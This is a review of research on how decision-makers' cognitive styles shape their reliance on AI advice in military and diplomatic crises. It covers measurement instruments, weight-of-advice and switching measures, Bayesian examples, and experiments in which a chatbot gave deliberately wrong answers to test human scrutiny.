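# How Decision-Makers' Cognitive Styles Shape Their Use of AI Advice in Crises

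## What cognitive style and trust in advice mean

Governments and armed forces increasingly give their officials AI-generated assessments, such as estimates of an adversary's intentions, lists of possible targets, and forecasts of where a flood will spread next. The officials still make the decisions, at least formally, and people who see the same advice often use it differently. Some of that variation may come from cognitive style, a person's habitual way of gathering information, reasoning, and deciding.

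In an invented case, a neighbouring state moves two brigades towards a disputed border, and a crisis cell in the foreign ministry has an hour to advise the minister. Its AI system, which combines satellite images with intercepted radio traffic, estimates a 70 per cent chance that the move is only an exercise. One official asks what evidence supports the other 30 per cent, finds that half the images are two days old, and recommends waiting for the next satellite pass. Her colleague, who has argued for months that the neighbour will attack, reads the 30 per cent as confirmation and recommends putting the army on alert.

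Cognitive style could explain the difference if she tends to check everything and he tends to want matters settled. But she may also have spent ten years reading satellite images, and he may have good reasons for his view that the system was never given. To attribute the difference to style, researchers would have to measure style separately from experience and access to information.

The software in this scene is a decision-support system, which supplies assessments, forecasts or recommended actions to a person who decides. The best-known military example in 2026 is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon and which merges imagery, radar and intelligence reports on one screen. Its image-recognition software draws yellow boxes round possible targets and blue outlines round friendly forces, and another tool proposes a weapon for each target (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon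 formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*). Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the number of users had doubled since January. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told in the same article how Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war against Iran. That figure measures pace and doesn't show how often anyone rejected a recommendation, or should have. The Marine Corps has since opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and the Coast Guard is pursuing it too (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Uses now extend to logistics, force readiness and budgeting (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*). One official described a tool that summarises State Department cables about basing and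 overflight rights, though The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* cautions that the account rests on a single interview. Other armed forces have their own systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists Ukrainian software that turns battlefield sensor data into recommendations and Israeli software that generates targets in Gaza. Stanley says Maven alone has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*), so a growing number of officials use the same system.

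### Style, ability, knowledge and values

*Cognitive Styles in Business and Management* (Armstrong and Cools, 2009), a review of 203 articles, adopts a 1978 definition of cognitive style as the characteristic way in which a person processes and evaluates information, solves problems and makes decisions. Psychologists usually add that these habits are stable, so a person who wants to see every option before buying a car should also want to see every option before advising a minister.

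Cognitive style differs from ability, which is how well people can think when a task demands it, including how much they can hold in memory at once. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, contrast abilities with dispositions, which govern whether people use those abilities. Someone may define a control group correctly in an exam but never think to look for one in ordinary life. Stanovich and Toplak also note that a disposition, unlike an ability, is not something to maximise. For example, an official who never stopped collecting points of view would never reach a decision.

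Expertise is knowledge of the subject, and differences in it can lead two people with the same cognitive style to opposite conclusions. Values are what a person wants or thinks important. They are harder to separate from style because the two correlate. Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf (2018), in *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, surveyed 476 British adults and found that those who enjoyed effortful thinking tended to value self-direction more (a correlation of .42) and conformity less (−.23). So if such people discount an AI system's advice, part of the reason may be that they dislike being told what to do. An attitude to AI is an opinion about one kind of adviser, and a few bad experiences with a chatbot can change it, whereas a cognitive style should also affect how a person uses advice from humans.

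Scholars disagree about whether people have styles in this strong sense. Research on them flourished from the 1940s to the 1970s, but cognitive scientists then lost interest, left with dozens of instruments and no common theory. Armstrong and Cools recount a later exchange in which one critic wanted researchers to abandon style labels altogether, and a defender replied that the weak evidence concerned learning styles, a related idea popular in schools. They also describe a disagreement, directly relevant to officials, about how intuition and analysis are related. The Cognitive Style Index, a questionnaire often used in management research, places people on a single scale from intuition to analysis, while the rival Rational-Experiential Inventory scores the two separately. An intuitive commander is unanalytic by definition on the first measure but may be strong in both on the second, which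 seems at least as plausible for someone with twenty years' service.

The *Decision Making Individual Differences Inventory* cites contradictory findings on whether cognitive style affects framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or as a loss. So any single result linking a cognitive style to the use of AI advice deserves some caution.

### The main measures

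*Decision Style Measures*, a directory from the University of British Columbia's Sauder School of Business, lists about twenty instruments, most of which ask people to describe themselves. Researchers judge such questionnaires partly by Cronbach's alpha, a number that normally falls between 0 and 1 and rises when people answer the items consistently. By convention, an alpha of .70 is acceptable. A high alpha does not prove that the items capture how a person behaves.

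**Need for cognition** is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. It is measured by self-report, with standard items such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems", which appears in *Need for affect, need for cognition, and the desire for independence*. The usual version has 18 items and an alpha generally between .80 and .90. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues got .94 from 821 Americans and .91 from a British group, all members of the public who took part online. Scores rise with intelligence, though the scale contains no problems to solve. They also rise a little with the wish to make a good impression (a correlation of .23 among 221 of the Americans).

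The need for cognition scale began with 45 items, and its developers kept the 34 that best separated university teachers from assembly-line workers, two groups that differ in schooling as well as in how much they enjoy thinking. A null result about cognitive style can also come from poor measurement. Researchers in one large replication project used six unvalidated items and failed to reproduce the classic finding that people high in need for cognition respond more to the strength of an argument. Other researchers then recovered the effect with the 18-item version.

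**Cognitive reflection** is the tendency to check a first intuitive answer. The Cognitive Reflection Test measures it by performance, using three short problems whose obvious answer is wrong. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and test-takers must work out the price of the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10.

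This test scores people's answers, so they can't do well just by thinking of themselves as careful. But it measures ability as well as style, and Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues simply call it a measure of cognitive ability. In Stanovich and Toplak's account, solving a problem with a tempting wrong answer requires suppressing the first response and then working out a better one. A person who answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem may never have checked, or may have checked and been unable to do the algebra. A study that attributes good use of AI advice to reflection should therefore also measure intelligence or numeracy. The test also has only three problems, so one remembered answer moves a person a third of the way up the scale, and the bat-and-ball problem is now very well known.

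**Need for closure** is the desire for a firm answer and discomfort with ambiguity. The psychologists Donna Webster and Arie Kruglanski published the standard self-report scale in 1994. In a typical item, respondents rate how much they dislike uncertain situations. The UBC Sauder directory lists the scale under motivation, together with need for cognition, which fits because it measures what people want from thinking rather than how well they think. Kruglanski also theorizes that circumstances such as time pressure can raise anyone's need for closure, so an official's score in calm conditions may be a poor guide to their need for closure in a crisis.

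**Actively open-minded thinking** is the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and to weigh it fairly. It is also measured by self-report, with items such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", where agreement lowers the score. Stanovich and Toplak recommend a 13-item version and estimate its alpha at .84. Shorter versions have lower alphas. *Cognitive styles and psi*, which compared researchers of the paranormal with sceptics and lay believers, reports .73 for ten items, and *The role of actively open-minded thinking*, a survey about genome-edited food, found .70 among Americans and .62 among the Swiss. Actively open-minded thinking overlaps partly with intelligence. In Stanovich and Toplak's battery of 20 tests of rational thinking, the 30-item version correlated with every test and predicted performance on 17 of them over and above cognitive ability.

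The wording of the items can distort the scores. Many items used to be about whether people should revise their "beliefs" in light of evidence, and religious respondents probably thought of their faith while secular ones thought of something easier to give up. When one group of researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between the scores and religious belief weakened from −.42 to −.20.

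The scale has a second weakness, which matters more for crises. High scorers avoid most reasoning errors better than low scorers, but they are no better at avoiding myside bias, the habit of producing and judging arguments in a way that favours what one already thinks. Stanovich and Toplak, who have spent 25 years on the scale, call this a paradox and report that several laboratories have found it. The scale would therefore probably fail to identify the official who read 30 per cent as confirmation, even though that seems an obvious use for it.

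**Decision-making style** is a person's usual manner of reaching decisions. Scott and Bruce set out in 1995 to measure four styles, and a fifth, the spontaneous, emerged from their data. Their General Decision-Making Style inventory has 25 self-report items. UBC Sauder's *General Decision Making Style (GDMS)* gives an example for each style:

- Rational: "I make decisions in a logical and systematic way."
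- Intuitive: "When I make decisions, I tend to rely on my intuition."
- Dependent: "I rarely make important decisions without consulting other people."
- Avoidant: "I avoid making important decisions until the pressure is on."
- Spontaneous: "I generally make snap decisions."

The alphas in Scott and Bruce's four samples varied widely, from .68 to .94. *Psychometric Study of Two Decision-Making Measures* (2024) again found the five-part structure in 1,562 adults, and *An examination of the general decision making style questionnaire* found that scores were reasonably consistent over time among British business students. *The Development and Validation of the Rational and Intuitive Decision Styles Scale* argues that the existing measures have conceptual and statistical faults and offers a ten-item replacement.

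Decision-making styles are only weakly linked to tested decision-making skill. UBC Sauder reports correlations of .22 for the rational style and −.29 for the spontaneous style, and no reliable correlation for the intuitive or dependent styles. A correlation of .22 accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences in skill between people. This suggests that the style inventory does not simply measure intelligence, and that it is a poor guide to competence.

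It is also one of the few style measures that researchers have given to military officers. Officers who wanted to make a good impression rated themselves as slightly more rational (a correlation of .20) and less spontaneous (−.18). In another study, officers with an avoidant style had more of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva before and during a test. The group was evidently small, since even a correlation of .53 met only the loosest usual threshold of significance. Neither study involved advice from a machine. The dependent style seems most relevant to such advice, but its items are about consulting *people*, and researchers would need to test whether someone who relies on colleagues will rely on software in the same way.

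Researchers can also measure cognitive style without questionnaires. Scholars who study national leaders score their speeches for integrative complexity, which is how far a person's statements distinguish several perspectives and connect them. The American defence research agency DARPA measures "key decision-maker attributes", tendencies that lead experts to choose differently when no answer is clearly right.

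### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief or attitude that an adviser can be depended on, while reliance is what a person does with the advice. A person can easily have one without the other. An officer who distrusts a targeting system may accept its recommendation because he has forty seconds left and no other information. Another officer may trust the system completely but still check every item because regulations require it. A survey of officers' trust in AI is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they use its advice.

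The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two officials each follow it 80 times. The first rejects exactly the 20 wrong answers and gets all 100 questions right. The second rejects 20 of the right answers, accepts all the wrong ones, and gets 60. Both agreed with the system equally often, so their rate of agreement alone can't be used to tell them apart. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite many experiments in which people relied too much or too little on advice, even when it came with an explanation.

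Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the system raised no alert. For example, a watch officer might not respond to an approaching boat that the system hasn't flagged. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. A review they cite found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied, perhaps because consistent accuracy led them to stop checking.

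Relying on a system's advice is a bias only when the user relies on it more than its accuracy warrants. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and the user has no information that the system lacks, accepting its advice is sensible, even though the user will still be wrong five times. Accepting one bad recommendation is therefore weak evidence of bias, but the evidence is much stronger if contradictory information was on the next screen.

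Algorithm aversion is rejecting algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it. The case fits the definition, but it is doubtful evidence that the crew disliked algorithms, because they were under extreme stress and might have misjudged a human colleague's report just as badly. A person can avoid automation bias without being averse to algorithms, and calibrated reliance would mean being free of both.

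The official who wanted the army on alert fits neither description very well. He did not defer to the system's assessment that an exercise was more likely than an attack, but he did not dismiss the system either. His behavior is closer to selective adherence, which means following algorithmic advice when it fits one's prior beliefs and ignoring it otherwise.

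## How acceptance, discounting and reinterpretation are measured

Selective adherence is hard to recognise without knowing what a person believed before receiving the advice. Psychologists usually find this out with a judge-adviser experiment, a design that Sniezek and Buckley described in 1995. The participant, or "judge", first estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an estimate from a human or algorithmic adviser and gives a final estimate. Some experimenters pay for accuracy to give participants a reason to use good advice.

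The standard score is the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an official puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent and an AI system puts it at 80. If her final estimate is 45 per cent, she has moved 15 of the 50 points between them, and her weight of advice is 0.30. If it is 70 per cent, the weight is 0.80. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it outright. A higher weight isn't necessarily better. If no attack was coming, she would have done better to stay near 30. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also distinguishes describing how much people rely on advice from judging whether they should have.

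The design lets researchers keep the advice the same and change only its label, so the quality of the advice can't explain any difference in how people use it. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, while those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30.

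### What the weight of advice misses

The formula works badly when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the official starts at 30 per cent, the system's figure is 32, and she ends at 35, her weight of advice is 2.5. If the system also arrives at 30, she has no score, because the formula divides by zero. Researchers therefore trim or discard such cases. For one analysis, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a study of 69 participants, kept only cases where the advice differed from the first estimate by at least five units, and clipped every score to the range from 0 to 1.

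Advice that matches a person's view can still affect them by making them more certain. An official who already expected an attack may keep the same estimate but stop looking for other explanations. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* therefore measures how advice changes both a person's best guess and the probabilities they assign to all the possible answers.

Weight of advice is also hard to interpret when people move away from the advice. An official might take a warning of 80 per cent as a sign that the enemy is feeding the system false signals, and lower her estimate from 30 to 20 per cent. Her weight of advice is then −0.20. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, explain that researchers typically change such scores to zero, as if the person had ignored the advice. They consider this a minor problem in most experiments, since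 most final estimates fall between the first estimate and the advice. It is a bigger problem in studies of reinterpretation, because changing the scores to zero hides the clearest cases of people reinterpreting advice.

Averages can also mislead. An average weight of 0.40 could mean that everyone moved 40 per cent of the way towards the advice, or that four people in ten adopted it and six ignored it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies with a model that separates declining, adopting and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall, but people differed a lot, and in some studies they declined advice more often than they compromised. Himmelstein (2022), who developed this kind of model, treats the initial choice among these responses as quick and easy, and the averaging as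 slower and more effortful. If he is right, cognitive style might affect whether people engage with advice at all but have little effect on how far they move once they do.

### The same alarm, different conclusions

Two people can also revise their estimates by different amounts because they disagree about what the advice means. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how. Suppose an official again puts the probability of an attack at 30 per cent, and the AI system then sounds an alarm. She believes the system sounds the alarm before 90 per cent of real attacks (its hit rate) and in 20 per cent of cases where no attack is coming (its false-alarm rate).

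Out of 100 such situations, 30 would end in an attack, and the system would sound the alarm in 27 of them. It would also sound the alarm in 14 of the 70 situations without an attack. Of these 41 alarms, 27 would be correct, so the official should now put the chance of an attack at 27/41, or about 66 per cent.

Her colleague also starts at 30 per cent and accepts the 90 per cent hit rate, but he believes the false-alarm rate is 60 per cent, perhaps because he remembers a month of alarms about routine exercises. In 100 cases, he would expect 27 real alarms and 42 false ones, so he should arrive at 27/69, or about 39 per cent.

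Both officials have reasoned correctly from what they believe. Yet if the system had displayed its conclusion as 66 per cent, his move from 30 to 39 would give him a weight of advice of only 0.25, and he would appear to discount the advice. To tell whether he is discounting it or reasoning from a belief that the system is often wrong, researchers would have to ask him how often he thinks it is wrong, preferably before the alarm sounds. If he already held that belief, it is a reason for his estimate, even if it is mistaken. If he starts to assume a higher false-alarm rate only after an alarm he dislikes, that looks much more like selective adherence.

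Different starting points have a similar effect. An official who first thought an attack 10 per cent likely, and who trusts the system as much as the first official does, should reach 33 per cent after the alarm (9 real alarms out of 27). Someone who ignores the starting point may hear "90 per cent hit rate" and conclude that an attack is 90 per cent likely. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) examines how it interacts with errors in the AI's advice.

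Even officials who agree on the probability may act differently. Suppose a defence adviser and a diplomat both put the chance of an attack at 66 per cent, and the minister asks each whether to mobilise. The defence adviser thinks failing to prepare for a real attack would be four times as bad as mobilising for nothing. The diplomat fears that a needless mobilisation could start a war, and considers it three times as bad as being caught unprepared.

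Each of them should recommend mobilising when the expected harm of waiting exceeds the expected harm of mobilising. If *p* is the chance of an attack, *M* the harm of missing a real one and *F* the harm of a needless mobilisation, this means mobilising when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). This threshold is 20 per cent for the defence adviser and 75 per cent for the diplomat, so at a 66 per cent chance of attack, the defence adviser recommends mobilising and the diplomat recommends waiting. An observer who saw only the recommendations might conclude that the diplomat had rejected the AI's warning, although she accepted it completely.

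### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can also check whether people followed the right advice. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the two errors "over-reliance" and "under-reliance". Kahn and colleagues code them as automation bias and algorithm aversion, although a single error doesn't establish either tendency.

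Cases in which the person first disagreed with the system are the most informative, because if they agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two fractions for cases of disagreement. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the system's answer when they were wrong and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the system was wrong.

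Two people can have the same switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the system's answer, but different accuracy. For example, two analysts each disagree with a system on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the system is right on 60 of them. The first analyst switches to the system's answer on 30 of those 60, so her relative AI reliance is 0.50. She keeps her own answer on 36 of the other 40, so her relative self-reliance is 0.90. She gets 66 answers right. The second analyst switches on 14 of the 60 and keeps his own answer on 20 of the 40, so his scores are 0.23 and 0.50, and he gets 34 answers right. Both analysts switched 34 times, so the switch fraction is 34 per cent for each.

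People can trust a system and still have good reason to keep their first answer, so a low switch fraction does not necessarily indicate distrust. Suppose a radar operator is 90 per cent sure that an aircraft is hostile, and a system that she believes is right 80 per cent of the time classifies it as friendly. By Bayes' rule, she should still think it 69 per cent likely to be hostile, so she keeps her answer. If she had been only 60 per cent sure at first, the same advice should have lowered her estimate to 27 per cent, and she should have switched, though her trust in the system would have been the same. In the first case, an experiment that records only her final classification would also miss the drop in her confidence from 90 to 69 per cent.

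Kahn and colleagues, who used a switching measure with West Point cadets, acknowledge that it can't fully distinguish distrust from confidence in one's first answer. Another experiment, by Logg and colleagues, comes closer to separating the two. Participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. 88 per cent chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66 per cent chose it over their own. Participants were about equally confident in the algorithm in both conditions, so the lower figure probably reflects a preference for their own judgement more than suspicion of algorithms.

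That preference is a problem when it rests on misplaced confidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found widespread overconfidence, which two minutes of training significantly reduced. An overconfident official would keep too many first answers even with a system she trusted. Researchers can measure overconfidence by asking people how many questions they think they got right and comparing that with their actual score, as in *Knowing About Knowing*.

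### The tendency to underweight advice

People usually give advice, whether from a person or a machine, less weight than they should to make their estimates as accurate as possible. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. Bailey and colleagues combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved their estimates, on average, 39 per cent of the way towards the advice. The true figure may be lower, because their tests suggested that studies with small effects were missing from the published literature.

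The usual benchmark is 50 per cent, which means averaging the two estimates. Averaging helps because errors often cancel out. If a convoy is 100 kilometres away and two people guess 80 and 110, their average of 95 is closer than either guess. If they guess 110 and 130, the average of 120 is worse than the first guess but better than the second. The benchmark assumes that both estimates are about equally accurate and that their errors are independent. An official should move more than halfway towards the estimate of a system that is much more accurate than she is. If she and the system both rely on the same outdated satellite image, averaging will help much less.

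People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. That should apply strongly to an AI system that displays a percentage and no evidence. People also respond to an adviser's reputation. Bailey and colleagues found that people gave advice an average weight of 32 per cent when the experimenters described the adviser as poor, 37 per cent when the description was neutral and 48 per cent when it was good. The accuracy of the advice had no independent effect. So officials might rely on a system largely because of how their superiors describe it, at least until they have seen it succeed or fail.

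The evidence on whether people discount AI advice more than human advice is mixed. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* found no significant difference. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), participants responded more to AI advice on three tasks, but more to human advice when they had to recognise sarcasm. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, argue that asking people to choose between two sources can lead to different conclusions from measuring how far they move towards each source's advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice does not predict if and how it is used*, found that people's stated preferences poorly predicted how they used advice about geopolitical events.

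Professionals can discount advice even more heavily. When Logg and colleagues gave forecasting tasks to 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public, the professionals gave less weight than the public did to advice from both people and algorithms. They were also less accurate than the public when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The experiment measured how often participants made forecasts at work and how familiar they were with algorithms, but not their cognitive style.

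Bailey and colleagues did not analyse personality or expertise, so they couldn't fill that gap. They found no effect of age, gender or how individualistic a participant's culture was. Sigmund's (2025) master's dissertation, *The Role of Decision Context and Cognitive Reflection in AI Advice Acceptance*, is a small direct test using financial and travel choices. He found no significant effect of cognitive reflection, but most participants kept their original choices, which left little variation for any trait to explain.

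### Where cognitive style could enter

Cognitive style could affect people's use of advice at several points, and an experiment that records only their final answer can't show which. The earliest is when they check the advice, where an official with a high need for cognition may be more likely to open the images behind an estimate. If the checking works, she should follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, though her overall switch fraction might not change.

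Style could also affect whether people delegate the decision to the AI system. The judge-adviser experiment can't measure this directly, because the judge always gives the final estimate. Researchers would have to let people delegate and see whether those with a dependent or avoidant decision-making style do so more often.

Reinterpretation is harder to observe because it depends on what a person believes about the system's errors. Scores for actively open-minded thinking may not predict it, because they are only weakly related to myside bias. Asking people to estimate the false-alarm rate before and after an alarm would at least show whether they change their estimates to suit their views.

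Finally, cognitive style could affect how readily an official acts on an estimate. An official with a high need for closure might choose a course of action when she puts the chance of an attack at 60 per cent because she dislikes waiting, while a colleague with the same estimate asks for another satellite pass. But she might also act then because she considers a missed attack far worse than a false alarm, so researchers would need to ask her how bad each mistake would be before attributing her decision to style.

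## Reflective thinking and the detection of wrong AI advice

People who enjoy effortful thinking, or who habitually check their first answer, should notice more of an AI system's mistakes. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested this idea in three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and main analyses recorded in advance, covering 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants came from a university laboratory and an online recruitment site, so the results describe members of the public rather than officials.

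### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. On a puzzle like the bat-and-ball problem, that answer would be 10 cents. Most participants had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to the puzzle and could choose whether and how much to use it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the rest, in random order. It sounded confident and gave a short explanation in both cases.

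In the first experiment, 359 people solved puzzles in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent right, while those with it got 71.0 per cent right when it was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed a correct answer 92.7 per cent of the time and a wrong one 79.8 per cent of the time. So they rejected about one in five of the wrong answers they read, though a little arithmetic would have exposed the mistakes.

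Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. But the experiments recorded people's answers, not how carefully they had thought about them. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation closely and found it convincing also counts as having surrendered. Following the chatbot may also have been reasonable. Participants had no way of knowing that the experimenters had tampered with it, and anyone who had seen ChatGPT solve harder problems had some reason to expect a right answer.

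If the chatbot was wrong exactly half the time, people with access to it got about 51 per cent right, slightly more than people without it, but their accuracy depended heavily on the chatbot's. They were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77 per cent on average, against 65 per cent for people without it. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

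### Time pressure, payment and feedback

The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people, giving about half of them 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest unlimited time. In the third, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. Participants in both experiments could consult the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which was placed at random and measured how well they did alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last two columns cover only frequent users, who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

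| Condition | Everyone, without AI | Frequent users, AI correct | Frequent users, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| No payment or feedback | 42.4 | 77.2 | 26.8 |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2 | 84.8 | 40.6 |

In the pooled data from Shaw and Nave's three experiments, correct chatbot advice raised accuracy with and without a time limit, but it did not make the time limit less harmful. The limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points both when people had no chatbot and when they had a correct one. Shaw and Nave conclude that a correct chatbot "buffered" the effect of time pressure, which is true in the sense that hurried people with good advice did much better than hurried people with none. The time limit did lower accuracy less among frequent users than among people who rarely opened the chat, but people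 chose how often to open it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People opened the chatbot on 49.9 per cent of puzzles with the timer and 53.9 per cent without, so time pressure did not make them consult it more. With the timer, they followed its correct answers less often (67.4 per cent against 80.3) and its wrong ones about as often (72.3 against 74.6). Some of that drop may come from people running out of time, since the experimenters marked unfinished puzzles as incorrect.

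A clearer effect appears in the pooled data for cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Across all conditions, they followed the wrong answer 73.2 per cent of the time, rejected it and found the right answer 19.7 per cent of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1 per cent of the time. With the timer, successful corrections fell to 6.2 per cent, while failed ones rose to 13.8 per cent. Some hurried people therefore seem to have suspected the chatbot but lacked the time to work out a better answer. An official under similar time pressure might distrust an AI warning but have no better assessment to use instead.

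Payment and feedback helped people tell good advice from bad. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20.0 per cent, and followed 92.2 per cent of its right ones, up from 87.6 per cent. If they had simply become more suspicious, they would have followed fewer of the right answers too. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Everyone who received payment also received feedback, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

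### Who followed the wrong answers

Because the puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, Shaw and Nave could not also use that test to measure participants' cognitive style. Instead, they measured need for cognition with five questionnaire items. They also measured trust in AI and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

In the first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition got more puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, and they consulted it less. Once they had consulted it, they were not reliably less likely to follow its advice. At least some of their advantage therefore probably came from solving puzzles on their own rather than from recognising bad advice. People with higher fluid intelligence were less likely to follow wrong answers even after opening the chat.

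The second experiment found no reliable link between following the chatbot's advice and either need for cognition or fluid intelligence. Its evidence on who consults the chatbot is inconsistent. In one analysis, frequent users had a clearly lower need for cognition than people who used the chatbot once or never (3.36 against 3.57). But only 485 people took part, and that test had about 2,400 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent observations. It seems to have counted each person several times, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. Another analysis found only a weak trend (p = 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05).

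The pooled data give the strongest support for the idea that people who enjoy thinking, or have a high need for cognition, catch more errors. Shaw and Nave report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two situations. The odds of a correct answer were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. Each standard deviation of need for cognition multiplied this ratio by 0.83, so the ratio would be about 13 for someone one standard deviation above average, which is higher than about 84 per cent of people. Being equally far above average in fluid intelligence would lower the ratio to about 11, and in trust in AI would raise it to about 45. On this measure, need for cognition has only a small effect, and even people who enjoy thinking still depend heavily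 on the quality of the advice.

The link is stronger when the analysis covers only cases where people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, and compares following that answer with rejecting it and finding the right one. An increase of one standard deviation in need for cognition multiplied the odds of following by 0.46. On average, people followed the wrong answer in about 79 per cent of these cases, which implies roughly 63 per cent for someone with a high need for cognition (one standard deviation above average). The equivalent figures are about 58 per cent for high fluid intelligence and 94 per cent for high trust in AI. These conversions probably overstate the differences, because the model estimates odds for a given person and puzzle, and such odds ratios usually shrink when averaged over a group.

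Payment and feedback multiplied the same odds by 0.38. This effect is slightly larger than the difference between an average person and one with a high need for cognition, although the estimate for payment and feedback is much less precise. The experimenters assigned payment and feedback at random, so they can conclude that these caused the improvement. They can't conclude that need for cognition caused the difference between people, because those with a high need for cognition may also have had better schooling or more practice at puzzles.

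Trust in AI has the largest effect, but the direction of causation is uncertain because participants filled in the questionnaires after the puzzles. Someone who had just relied on the chatbot for half an experiment and never learned that it was wrong might well report trusting AI more. The order could also have affected need-for-cognition scores, if people who struggled with the puzzles then said they disliked thinking.

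The first experiment also measured need for closure. It had no reliable link with accuracy or with opening the chat, but people who scored high on it were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answer once they had asked. This was one result among many, and it only just passed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.036). The finding is worth testing again on officials, because a crisis gives people many reasons to want a firm answer.

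### Results that do not fit

An older experiment seems to point the other way. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) asked 202 American online workers to judge whether patients had diabetes from six facts, such as age and blood glucose. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that was right 87 per cent of the time. One group saw the AI's recommendation immediately, another had to give their own answer before seeing it (a form of cognitive forcing), and another saw only which two facts had most influenced the recommendation. After judging 30 patients, everyone took the three-problem Cognitive Reflection Test. The researchers classed people who solved all three problems as reflective and those who solved none as intuitive.

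Reflective people were more influenced by immediate recommendations than anyone else. They were also more influenced when they answered first and the AI system then agreed with them. When it contradicted their first answer, the study found no difference between the styles. Intuitive people gave more weight to the facts the AI system highlighted than moderately reflective people did, but did not differ significantly from fully reflective people.

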